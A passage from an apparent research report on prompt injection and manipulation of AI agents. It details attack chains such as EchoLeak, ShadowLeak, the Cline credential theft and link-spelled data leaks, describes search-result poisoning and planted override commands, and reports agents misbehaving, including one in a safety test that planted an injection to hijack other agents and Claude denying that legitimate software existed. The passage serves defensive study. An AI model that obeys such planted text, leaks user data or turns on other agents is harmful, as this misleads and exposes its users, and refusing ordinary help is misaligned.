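The *New York Times* test shows that an injection can affect a model's search for evidence as well as its answer. The researchers told Bing Chat to hide anything from the newspaper's website and, if asked about the newspaper, to convince the user that it was untrustworthy. In a summary of the day's headlines, the *Times* appeared among the links but not in the text. When the user asked about it directly, Bing Chat replied that the newspaper had lost its credibility. Asked for evidence, it summarised a Wikipedia article on controversies at the *Times* and the newspaper's own published corrections. In one session it also cited a report that Twitter had removed the newspaper's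 verification badge, which has nothing to do with accuracy. It had run new searches to find support for its claim. A user who checked the links would have found real articles, many of them presumably accurate, so the manipulation relied largely on the selection of evidence.

The researchers also had Bing Chat favour one camera brand while presenting its answers as unbiased, and compared this to search engine optimisation, the practice of tuning web pages to rank higher. They argued that an attacker who controls a search chatbot's answers can also spread disinformation to its large existing audience. This was their reply to the common objection that AI disinformation is less worrying because spreading false stories is harder than writing them.

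### How much the demonstrations prove

Greshake and colleagues report no success rates. They explain that these are hard to measure in open-ended conversation, where the result depends on what the user asks and on whether the model stays convincing over several replies. They do say that the injections often worked on the first attempt, and they left spelling mistakes in them to show how little skill was involved. The attacks were clearly feasible, and apparently easy, on the systems of early 2023, but readers can't tell from the paper how reliably a given injection would have worked.

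The evidence about people is even weaker. The "journalist" knew that the chatbot was trying to get a name and a click, and kept talking to see what it would do. A real journalist might have ended the conversation at the first mention of a secret community. The researchers admit that some of the output was blatant or unbelievable, and they left it to future user studies to measure how well the deception works.

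The mock applications also made the attacker's job easier. In the printed GPT-4 examples, the software passed tool results to the model as system messages, so the email that spread itself through the address book had the same marker as the developer's instructions. Today's agents usually have a separate section for tool results, which would have given GPT-4 a clearer signal that the email didn't come from the developer. Some of the intrusion tests also started with a model that the researchers assumed was already compromised, so they show what an attacker could do after compromising it.

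The results were weakest for Copilot. Injected comments could change its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on context and was considerably smaller inside larger programs. Copilot selects which snippets of code its model receives, and the researchers didn't know how it selected them.

The Bing Chat tests used local files, which left some doubt about whether text on a public page would work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, soon showed that it could. He added a line in white text to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) reports that he later got a biography which said he had won several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

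In the February version of their paper, Greshake and colleagues called the social engineering skills of the models they tested "not impressive". The models often forgot to ask for the user's name, or never sent it to the attacker. In the later version, GPT-4 and Bing Chat followed long injections and adapted to the conversation. This informal comparison suggests that better models were better at manipulation once hijacked. Better models are not necessarily easier to hijack, though, and the 6,000 emails that failed to hijack an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that some recent ones are much harder.

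### What the vendors changed

Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers, and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. For a time, Bing Chat would not read pages hosted on GitHub Pages. OpenAI didn't comment, but it had just published a message format that labelled the source of each piece of text. Its developers hoped the format would help to "eventually solve injections". Later research on how models confuse roles helps explain why it didn't. In April, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet at this point".

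Vendors had more success blocking particular consequences. Bing Chat could display images from any web address, and a browser contacts that address to load the image. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes an injection that used this to send a summary of the page and the conversation to an outside server. The injected text made Bing Chat print a success message immediately and start the transfer two turns later, which showed how much control an attacker had. The researcher reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it, apparently in part by allowing images from only a few trusted domains. The fix blocked one way of stealing data, but it would not stop an injection from changing what Bing Chat told its user.

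Microsoft later adopted that approach more generally. Microsoft (2025) assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to prevent damage by restricting what data the model can reach, blocking known ways of leaking it, and asking for the user's consent to certain actions. It also marks untrusted text and runs a classifier to catch attacks. But it treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or unintended actions. That might exclude attacks that slant a summary without leaking anything, which are the ones that matter most for an attention-guarding agent.

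*Not What You've Signed Up For* had already described part of this difficulty. A supervising model that doesn't read the retrieved text might detect a scam from the output alone, but would probably miss disinformation, because detecting a false summary requires reading the text it summarises. If the supervisor does read that text, the same injection might compromise it too.

### Which predictions came true

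Attackers now use both of the main delivery routes, passive and active. On the passive route, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. On the active route, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that target the human reader and their AI assistant at once. Microsoft lists indirect injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

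A randomised trial with 502 participants gives the name-stealing demonstration some support. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) found that chatbots instructed to extract personal information got significantly more of it than benign ones. The instructions were in the system prompt, so the trial tested how people respond to a malicious chatbot, not whether a stranger's web page can turn a chatbot malicious.

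## Which attacks on deployed agents have been documented since?

Since 2023 companies have connected their assistants to people's email, files and browsers, and researchers have repeatedly used injected text to make these products leak data. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations that researchers reported to the vendor. But in at least one case an outsider used injection to attack a company, and its customers downloaded the tampered software about 4,000 times.

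### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's work by searching the emails and files that the person asking is allowed to open. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal from them by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the attacker phrased them as an ordinary request to the employee. The email also asked for any reply not to mention it.
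2. Later, the employee asked Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search retrieved the email, and the model read it alongside internal documents.
3. The model answered and added an image. The image's web address led to the attacker's server and contained confidential text from the context window. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a format that puts the address on a separate line.
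4. The employee's app tried to load the image. It accepted images only from approved domains, which ruled out the attacker's server. However, a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain would fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker sent the data through Teams.

The data was sent out as soon as the answer appeared, without a click, and the employee saw at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, saying it knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

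Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. The Bing Chat flaw of 2023 also leaked conversations through an image, and Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. EchoLeak was serious because the attacker needed little more than an employee's email address, and the employee only had to keep using Copilot normally.

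*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web and can connect to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address that contained the data. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer might not detect it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

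### Leaks through approved domains

Several later attacks also used a domain that the vendor had approved. In January 2026 Willison described one on Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one email made the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones. The app could load images from the Google domain that hosts Google Forms. A form can record data from the same kind of request that loads an image, so the attacker only had to create one. Superhuman treated the report as high priority and issued a fix.

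The same month, the security company PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's file-upload service. The injected text supplied the attacker's account key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. In May, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the email.

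### A name spelled out in links

A July 2026 attack on the ordinary Claude chatbot is closer to what an attention-guarding agent would face, because it stole what the assistant remembered about its user. Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks by letting Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't have it put a secret into a new address and visit it. Ayush Paul got around this restriction, and Willison, who had admired the design, explains how.

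Claude could also open links on pages it had already visited. Paul built a website where he claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users, and asked them to find the user's profile by browsing alphabetically. Each page had links for the next letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from the website's log, where the sequence of Claude's requests spelled them out. The site showed the trap only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude, so a person checking the page would not have seen it.

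Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched. That restriction would be hard to apply to an attention-guarding agent, which follows links to find things to read. Such an agent could also leak information about its user without spelling it out. If a page offered a different link for each political party's supporters, an agent that chose the link to suit its user would reveal the user's politics in one request.

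### Cline

Cline is a coding agent. Its developers used a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports that people filed on GitHub, the site where they keep its code. Anyone could file a report, its title went into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how to get from there to Cline's releases, in a chain that Willison summarises:

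1. The attacker files a report with a title that looks like an error message and says Claude must install a certain package before continuing.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The sorting job has no access to the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shares a store of temporary files with the job that builds the nightly release. The attacker's code overfills the store, which makes GitHub delete the old files, and then puts tampered ones in their place.
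4. The nightly job loads the tampered files, which steal the publishing credentials.

Cline had known about the vulnerability since Khan reported it on 1 January 2026, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Somebody else found Khan's publicly available test code and used it before Cline acted or Khan published. Khan says in a statement recorded by the AI Incident Database that he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository.

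Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that on 17 February someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. About eight hours later Cline published a clean version and revoked the credential. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads by then at roughly 4,000. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline also removed the sorting agent and replaced its long-lived publishing credential with a safer method.

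Cline stresses that the package contained no malicious code, but the intruder could have used the same credential to publish software that stole passwords. The intruder's motive is unclear.

### The permissions behind a leak

Willison calls the combination behind these thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Copilot could read internal files, received email from strangers and loaded images automatically. The Claude chatbot had its memories, read web pages and could follow links. An attention-guarding agent would have much the same combination. In Cline's case, the permissions were split between an agent that read strangers' text and a separate job that held the valuable secrets. Shared files connected the two, so checking each one's permissions separately would have missed the danger.

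Vendors often respond by closing the route by which the data left, because an assistant without access to private data or outside text would be much less useful. This can stop a theft even when the model follows the injected instructions, but it doesn't stop those instructions from changing what the user reads.

Håkon Måløy demonstrated a self-spreading prompt injection in Microsoft Word's Copilot in July 2026. If a user drafts a document from a source that contains hidden instructions, Copilot may follow them and alter the draft. It may also copy the instructions into the new document, which can then spread them to later drafts that use it as a source. Greshake and colleagues had shown a self-spreading email in 2023, but only in a mock application. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, and Willison reports that no existing measure covers the whole class of attack.

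### Hijacks that did not rely on injected text

Some of the best-known attacks on agents in 2026 did not use prompt injection. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July, and argued that the attacks followed the same pattern. The first involved Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude use websites for the user. The company Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake a user's click and start any of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail.

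The user would have to install the malicious extension first. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an approval box would then appear by default before the task ran, but users can turn that off. TechRadar (2026) gives a severity score of 7.7 with approvals on and 9.6 with them off. The flaw was still present in the version current that July. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that in September a researcher used a malicious extension to take over five browser-based AI assistants, including Gemini Live in Google's Chrome and the assistant in Perplexity's Comet. Google and Microsoft issued patches.

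In these attacks, the extension sent its request through a channel that normally carries the user's own requests, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have followed it. The fix has to come from the surrounding software, which could check whether a click was real.

Browser agents have also been attacked through websites. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes an earlier flaw, since patched, that let a malicious site insert prompts into the same Claude extension. In June, the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

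A website can also hijack an agent through files. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to download an archive and run a harmless-looking program, which then loaded malicious code from the archive. He put the success rate at 80%. Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the product's safety classifier blocked Claude's command. None of the 720 injection attempts in a test of Claude Code commissioned by Anthropic had succeeded, so an agent that passes an injection test can still be hijacked.

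### What people have planted on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary web pages contain injections. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then reviewed the matches, because many pages quote injections only to discuss them. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 in two databases of internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

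| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of total | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the AI system or its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues had no category for jokes, but many of the disruptive injections may be jokes or attempts to annoy companies that scrape websites. The most common text in the collection, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. The promotional injections are requests for AI systems to recommend a product, cite a page or write only positive reviews. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the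 system prompt and only four targeted other secrets.

Google's security researchers also searched Common Crawl and found pranks, advertising, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. The attempts at theft mostly did not use the methods researchers published in 2025. Detections in Google's malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

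Security companies report a larger share of hostile injections. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 live cases and reports that attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its wider data. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in only 157 injections, or 1% of their total, probably because a security company's data include more malicious sites than a general archive does. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified examples, some aimed at fraud or at stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August 2026.

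### How many have worked

These counts measure attempts, and none shows that a planted injection succeeded against someone's agent. In December 2025, Unit 42 found one of the more elaborate attempts on a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained hidden text, aimed at any AI system reviewing the ad, claiming that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad checker.

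To estimate how well such text might work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers supplied only the page's text, and it reached 8% for small models. Models may have followed injections less often when the code was included because code often reveals that a sentence is hidden from human readers. But pages with code were also often too long for the models to process, so part of the difference does not reflect resistance to the injections. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

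Few successful attacks by real attackers have been publicly confirmed, and Cline is the clearest case. Hackers also took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address, but they typed the request themselves, and Willison thinks it barely counts as prompt injection. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent with internet access mistook a real software project for part of its task and hid an injection in a bug report to try to hijack other coding agents. The institute said the agent's attacks were unsuccessful.

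Attacks that manipulate what a person reads are probably less likely to be documented than other kinds. A victim can notice a stolen credential or a deleted file, but a person whose digest led with the wrong story would have little reason to suspect an injection.

The count suggests that an agent that reads feeds faces a lower risk than in the earlier illustration, which assumed that one item in 10,000 carried an injection and so gave 3,000 hijacks a day among 10 million users. At one in 124,000, with the other assumptions unchanged, there would be about 240 a day. Most of the injections counted would also do little to a digest, and only 220 of the 12,075 in the crawl were in comments or other user posts. But Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where an attention-guarding agent would do much of its reading. Google acknowledges that injections have appeared there too and plans to study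 them separately.

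## Can injected text change what an assistant recommends or tells its user?

Someone may want a user's assistant to recommend their product or repeat their view rather than reveal passwords, and an attention-guarding agent makes recommendations all day. An outsider can try to influence what the agent says by planting an instruction for it to follow, publishing false content for it to draw on, or controlling which ordinary items it reads. Only the first is prompt injection in the strict sense. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still be steered, because an agent that repeats a false claim or works from a lopsided set of posts is still doing the task its user gave it.

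### Planted instructions

Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to cite it in future conversations. The researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in 60 days of links from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools supply the code for the buttons, so adding one takes little skill.

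The prompt reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so even a model that could perfectly tell its user's words from a stranger's would have reason to obey it, although the user only wanted a summary. The effect can also last much longer than the visit. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that stores a note calling one outlet the most reliable news source, and later summarizes the day's news from that outlet alone.

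Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many succeeded. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot.

Job applicants use a cruder method, hiding commands to the AI in their résumés. At Indeed, a large job site, Akdemir and Levy collected real examples for *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, all in tiny white type that a recruiter wouldn't see. Most told the AI to disregard its instructions and praise the applicant. To test whether this works, they prepared ten similar passages, including appeals to pity and a threat to shut the model down, and inserted them into résumés from 1,564 applicant-job pairs. A model graded each applicant from 0 to 4 on each of the job's criteria, where 0 meant that the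 résumé contained no evidence of meeting it. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of zeros, which was about 34% without an attack.

The test covered 1,200 combinations of passage, model and defence. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted all ten passages without any added defence, and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini resisted them all when the prompt included suitable warnings and kept the résumé separate. This is encouraging for employers, but the test used only ten fixed passages, and applicants can change their wording.

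Commands did better against the search assistants of 2024. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, collected manufacturers' web pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each, and asked models for recommendations. They scored each product by its place in the answer. With *n* products, the one that the model mentioned in place *i* scored

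s = n − i + 1

and a product that it left out scored 0. The researchers then added text to the top of a low-ranked product's page and had another model refine that text to raise the product's average score. This reliably promoted low-ranked products, and the same texts worked on Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that people usually can't tell from a list of recommendations whether somebody tampered with it, because they don't know what the right order would have been. The same is true of a feed.

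In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) built web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34% of the time. When the camera's page contained an injection, Bing recommended it 59.4% of the time, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

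They also tested how models choose between news sources, which is closer to the work of an attention-guarding agent. GPT-4 and Claude 3 could pick from several plugins, each claiming to fetch news from one outlet or from many. When a plugin's description contained an attack, the models were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose it as the other news plugins. In some cases its selection rate rose from zero to over 90%.

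These attacks create a prisoner's dilemma for sellers. When four products competed, each seller did better by attacking, no matter how many of the others had already done so. But once several had attacked, the assistant recommended all of them less often than if nobody had. Sellers therefore have little reason to stop when attacks become common.

The invented cameras ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so Nestaas and colleagues had to tell the assistant to look on their website, which a real customer would not do. They partly addressed this limitation by adding a footnote to their research group's GitHub page, which already ranked well, saying that the page was the only reliable source about the group. When asked about the group, GPT-4o and Perplexity told users that the GitHub page was the most reliable source. The researchers reported their findings in March 2024, and Microsoft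 added protections.

### False content without a command

By 2026, hidden commands had almost stopped working on search agents, at least in the tests of 13 models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prepared 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced up to three of the ten real search results with fakes promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer recommended that product or service.

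| What the attacker planted | Average success rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---:|---:|
| A hidden command | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence, with no command | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

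The hidden commands and false evidence were in the same invisible parts of the page. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in 2.3% of cases when the text was a command, and in 18.2% when the text presented the same claim as evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches models to recognise and refuse instructions, and the false evidence doesn't contain any.

Fake sources were particularly effective when they appeared to agree. On Gemini 3 Flash, one fake source succeeded in 39% of cases, two different ones in 55%, and three in 77%. Repeating a single source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. An agent that reads social media would probably be an easy target for this, since one person can post from several accounts.

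Models varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, and often remarked that the planted pages might be coordinated. But its caution made it less helpful in a smaller test, where ten users wanted add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Even without an attack, Claude gave none of them a useful answer, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or a way to install the add-on existed. GPT-5.4-mini helped all ten, but when three fake sources endorsed an invented add-on, it told all ten how to install it.

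These rates apply when the attacker has already got the fake pages into the top results. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fake pages and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. A second judge from another company agreed with it on a sample.

Attackers who can't get their own page to rank well can write on one that already does. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. They gave three open-source systems 176 questions on 11 topics. The agents chose their own search terms but kept retrieving the same Reddit threads and YouTube pages, which makes their reading easier to predict. Pages from sites where the public can post made up 17–23% of those retrieved.

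For each topic and system, the researchers chose the public page that came up most often and wrote about 13 words recommending something they had invented. Software inserted these words into the search result before it reached the agent, leaving the real page unchanged. In one case, 12 words praising a non-existent Mexican restaurant in a Reddit result led an agent to call it "highly recommended". The sentence advised diners rather than instructing the agent, so a model trained to ignore commands from web pages would have no obvious reason to discard it.

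The attack can only work if the agent retrieves the page, so the share of all reports that mention the invention is

P(mention) = P(retrieved) × P(mention | retrieved)

Across the three systems, the agent retrieved the edited page in 57–76% of runs. When it did, 38–51% of its reports mentioned the invention, so 22–37% of all reports mentioned it. For a system called Co-STORM, the rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, which gives about 31% of all reports. Editing three pages instead of one raised the overall range to 33–46%.

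When Co-STORM retrieved the page, it named the invented business in 89% of its reports about brunch, but the invented investment in only 30% of those about cryptocurrency. Longer pages gave limited protection. In a test with whole Reddit threads, the invention still appeared in 30–53% of reports when the agent retrieved the added text, even though that text was less than 4% of the retrieved material.

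After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said people were already trying this on their forums. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions based on real posts about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist. A common filter for unnatural text would not have helped, because the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine posts.

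All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models might be less likely to accept false claims. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete the comment, and the delay before a search engine indexes it. The researchers considered it unethical to plant false claims on the live web, so they did not attack commercial products. They found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to sites where the public can post, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research, so the two products may differ a lot in their exposure to this attack.

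The data tools that agents use can also give them false information. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed 23-turn investment conversations from ten users with seven models, once with accurate data and once with manipulated data. Ten stocks each had a risk score *r* from 1 to 5, and the manipulated tool reported 6 − *r*, so Tesla's score dropped from 5 to 1 and Procter & Gamble's rose from 1 to 5. The researchers also changed the volatility and return figures to match, added misleading headlines, and included a very risky fund labelled as safe.

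A turn counted as unsuitable if it recommended any stock that was too risky for the user's stated tolerance. With manipulated data, 65–93% of turns were unsuitable, depending on the model. A later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock* (ICML 2026), covers eight models and reports a range of 65–99%.

These percentages overstate the attack's effect. Even with accurate data, 46–78% of turns were unsuitable, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the manipulation raised the share by about 14 percentage points, from 78.3% to 92.6%. The attacker also controlled the data feed, which requires far more access than posting online. When the researchers changed only the headlines, which is closer to what a stranger could do, Claude recommended different stocks, but the share of unsuitable turns barely changed, at 78.7%.

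The study's more useful result concerns how people measure recommendations. Wu and colleagues used a standard score called NDCG, which gives an item more credit the higher it ranks:

DCG = Σₖ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Here rel(k) is the relevance of the item in place *k*, and NDCG divides the total by the best total possible. In this dataset, an item's relevance was the same for every user, so a risky stock could score as well as a safe one even for a cautious investor, and Claude's NDCG fell only from 0.744 to 0.723. When the researchers gave no credit for stocks that were too risky for the user, the models kept only 51–74% of the score they had earned with accurate data. The makers of an attention-guarding agent could make the same mistake if they judged its feeds by what people in general find relevant.

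False data also corrupted the agent's notes about its user, even though nobody had planted an instruction to remember anything. One user began with a low tolerance for risk. By the third turn with manipulated data, the agent had changed this to "moderate" in its notes, partly because its own earlier recommendations made the user look more adventurous. By the twelfth turn it had written "high", while the agent with accurate data had only reached "moderate". An attention-guarding agent could make the same mistake if it treated what it had already shown someone as evidence of what they wanted.

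The models' responses rarely challenged the data, and detecting a problem didn't necessarily help. In one experiment in *Sell Me This Stock*, a check against a leading model's own knowledge flagged the manipulation in 99–100% of turns but did not make its recommendations more suitable overall.

### One-sided selection of ordinary items

An agent can also get a distorted picture when nobody has injected any text, if the system that supplies its reading favours one side. The company running the candidate source could distort an attention-guarding agent's picture in this way.

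Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave models sets of short, ordinary arguments about remote work, some favouring the office and others favouring working from home. In one version, the model played an undecided professional scrolling through a feed and chose to like, share or skip each post. It then made six decisions about company policy, each with an office-centred, a mixed and a remote-centred option. The feed's effect is the difference between the model's average choices after the two kinds of feed, where 1 means a shift of one option, such as from hybrid to fully remote work.

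The effect of a 45-post feed varied greatly across seven families of mostly small open-weight models; it was 0.83 for OLMo 3 and 0.13 for LFM2.5. Models that were easy to steer with a feed also tended to be easy to steer with a fixed set of documents, so the scrolling and reacting were not essential.

Testing every model on long feeds would be expensive, so Usman proposed a short test, the "counterfactual evidence audit". It compares a model's decisions after five posts for one side with its decisions after five mirrored posts for the other. In three held-out model families, the test correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 sizeable effects of a full feed. But the rule for flagging risky combinations of model and task missed four of the 13, so a good result does not show that a model is safe.

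Several of the experiments found no reliable effect. In a matched comparison, reordering posts had no significant effect on any model, although choosing one-sided posts changed one model's decisions. Warning the models that an untrusted system had selected the documents, perhaps to favour one viewpoint, made little difference on average. In three versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, none of the 18 effects of the full set of documents was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the largest was 0.40. The combinations of version and task that showed a larger effect with five documents also tended to show a larger one with 45, so the selection probably had some effect on Codex, but Codex was much harder to steer than the most susceptible small models.

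Generalising from this study to political news or health advice would be risky. All the posts were synthetic and about remote work, and nobody checked with human readers that the two sides' arguments were equally persuasive. The three-way choices may also have hidden small changes or exaggerated borderline ones.

Even a balanced set of evidence shifts a model's answers. Across the seven families, answers after a balanced set differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 of an option from those given when the models had read nothing. Even an honest candidate source would therefore have some influence on an agent's decisions.

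### Would a reader notice?

Microsoft counted planted prompts, and the other studies measured what the assistant produced. None measured whether users believed the output or acted on it. Chen and colleagues came closest by having a separate model, which was not told about the attack, rate how credible each answer seemed on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers averaged 0.79 when the attack failed and 0.39 when it succeeded, so a careful reader might notice that something was wrong. The agents were worse at judging their own answers. When attacks on questions about consumer technology succeeded, the agents rated their answers 0.61 on average, while the separate model rated the same answers 0.30.

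Counting only outright recommendations also misses smaller changes. When the chain of a fake authority, review and forum post failed to produce a recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases. With hidden commands, this happened in 2.5% of such cases, which may mostly be ordinary variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues found that a poisoned report was usually very similar to the clean report on the same question, which is unsurprising when the attack adds a sentence or two. A filter that flags unusual reports would therefore probably miss it.

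## Can models be trained, or inputs filtered, so that injections fail?

Developers can train a model to ignore planted commands, or filter the text before the model reads it. Both methods make injections fail much more often, and recent models resist far more of them than earlier ones did. Neither method has stopped attackers who study a defence and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

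### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. *Spotlighting* adds markers that separate outside text from trusted text, and tells the model what they mean. *Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last. *Paraphrasing* uses another model to reword the outside text first, in the hope that any planted command will be lost.

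He and colleagues tried five ready-made attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The attacks succeeded in 33% of runs without a defence, 29% with Spotlighting and 17% with sandwiching. The most effective attack succeeded in about 46% of runs with or without Spotlighting. The model can ignore these defences, just as it can ignore the role markers in a prompt.

### Training models to ignore planted commands

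Other defences change the model itself. Developers can train it to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by source. The system prompt comes first and the user's message second, while text from tools has no authority of its own. OpenAI trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B this way.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", reserves one part of the prompt for instructions and another for data. Its designers then fine-tune the model on examples with commands planted in the data. He and colleagues describe how this kind of training works for an agent. The developers first record the actions a₁, …, a_T that the agent takes when all its data are clean. They then plant an injection, which turns the context at step *t* into Hₜ′, and adjust the model to reduce

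L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | Hₜ′)

averaged over many examples. Here π(aₜ | Hₜ′) is the probability that the model gives to the original action after reading the contaminated context. L is small when the model still does what it did without the injection. The neighbourhood digest agent would learn to open with the road closure even with the plant seller's sentence in its context.

SecAlign pairs each contaminated context with two responses, one that serves the user and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the first. A successor, SecOPD, trains the model to imitate a teacher that sees the same data without the injection.

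Developers can also use reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts the task itself and receives a reward at the end:

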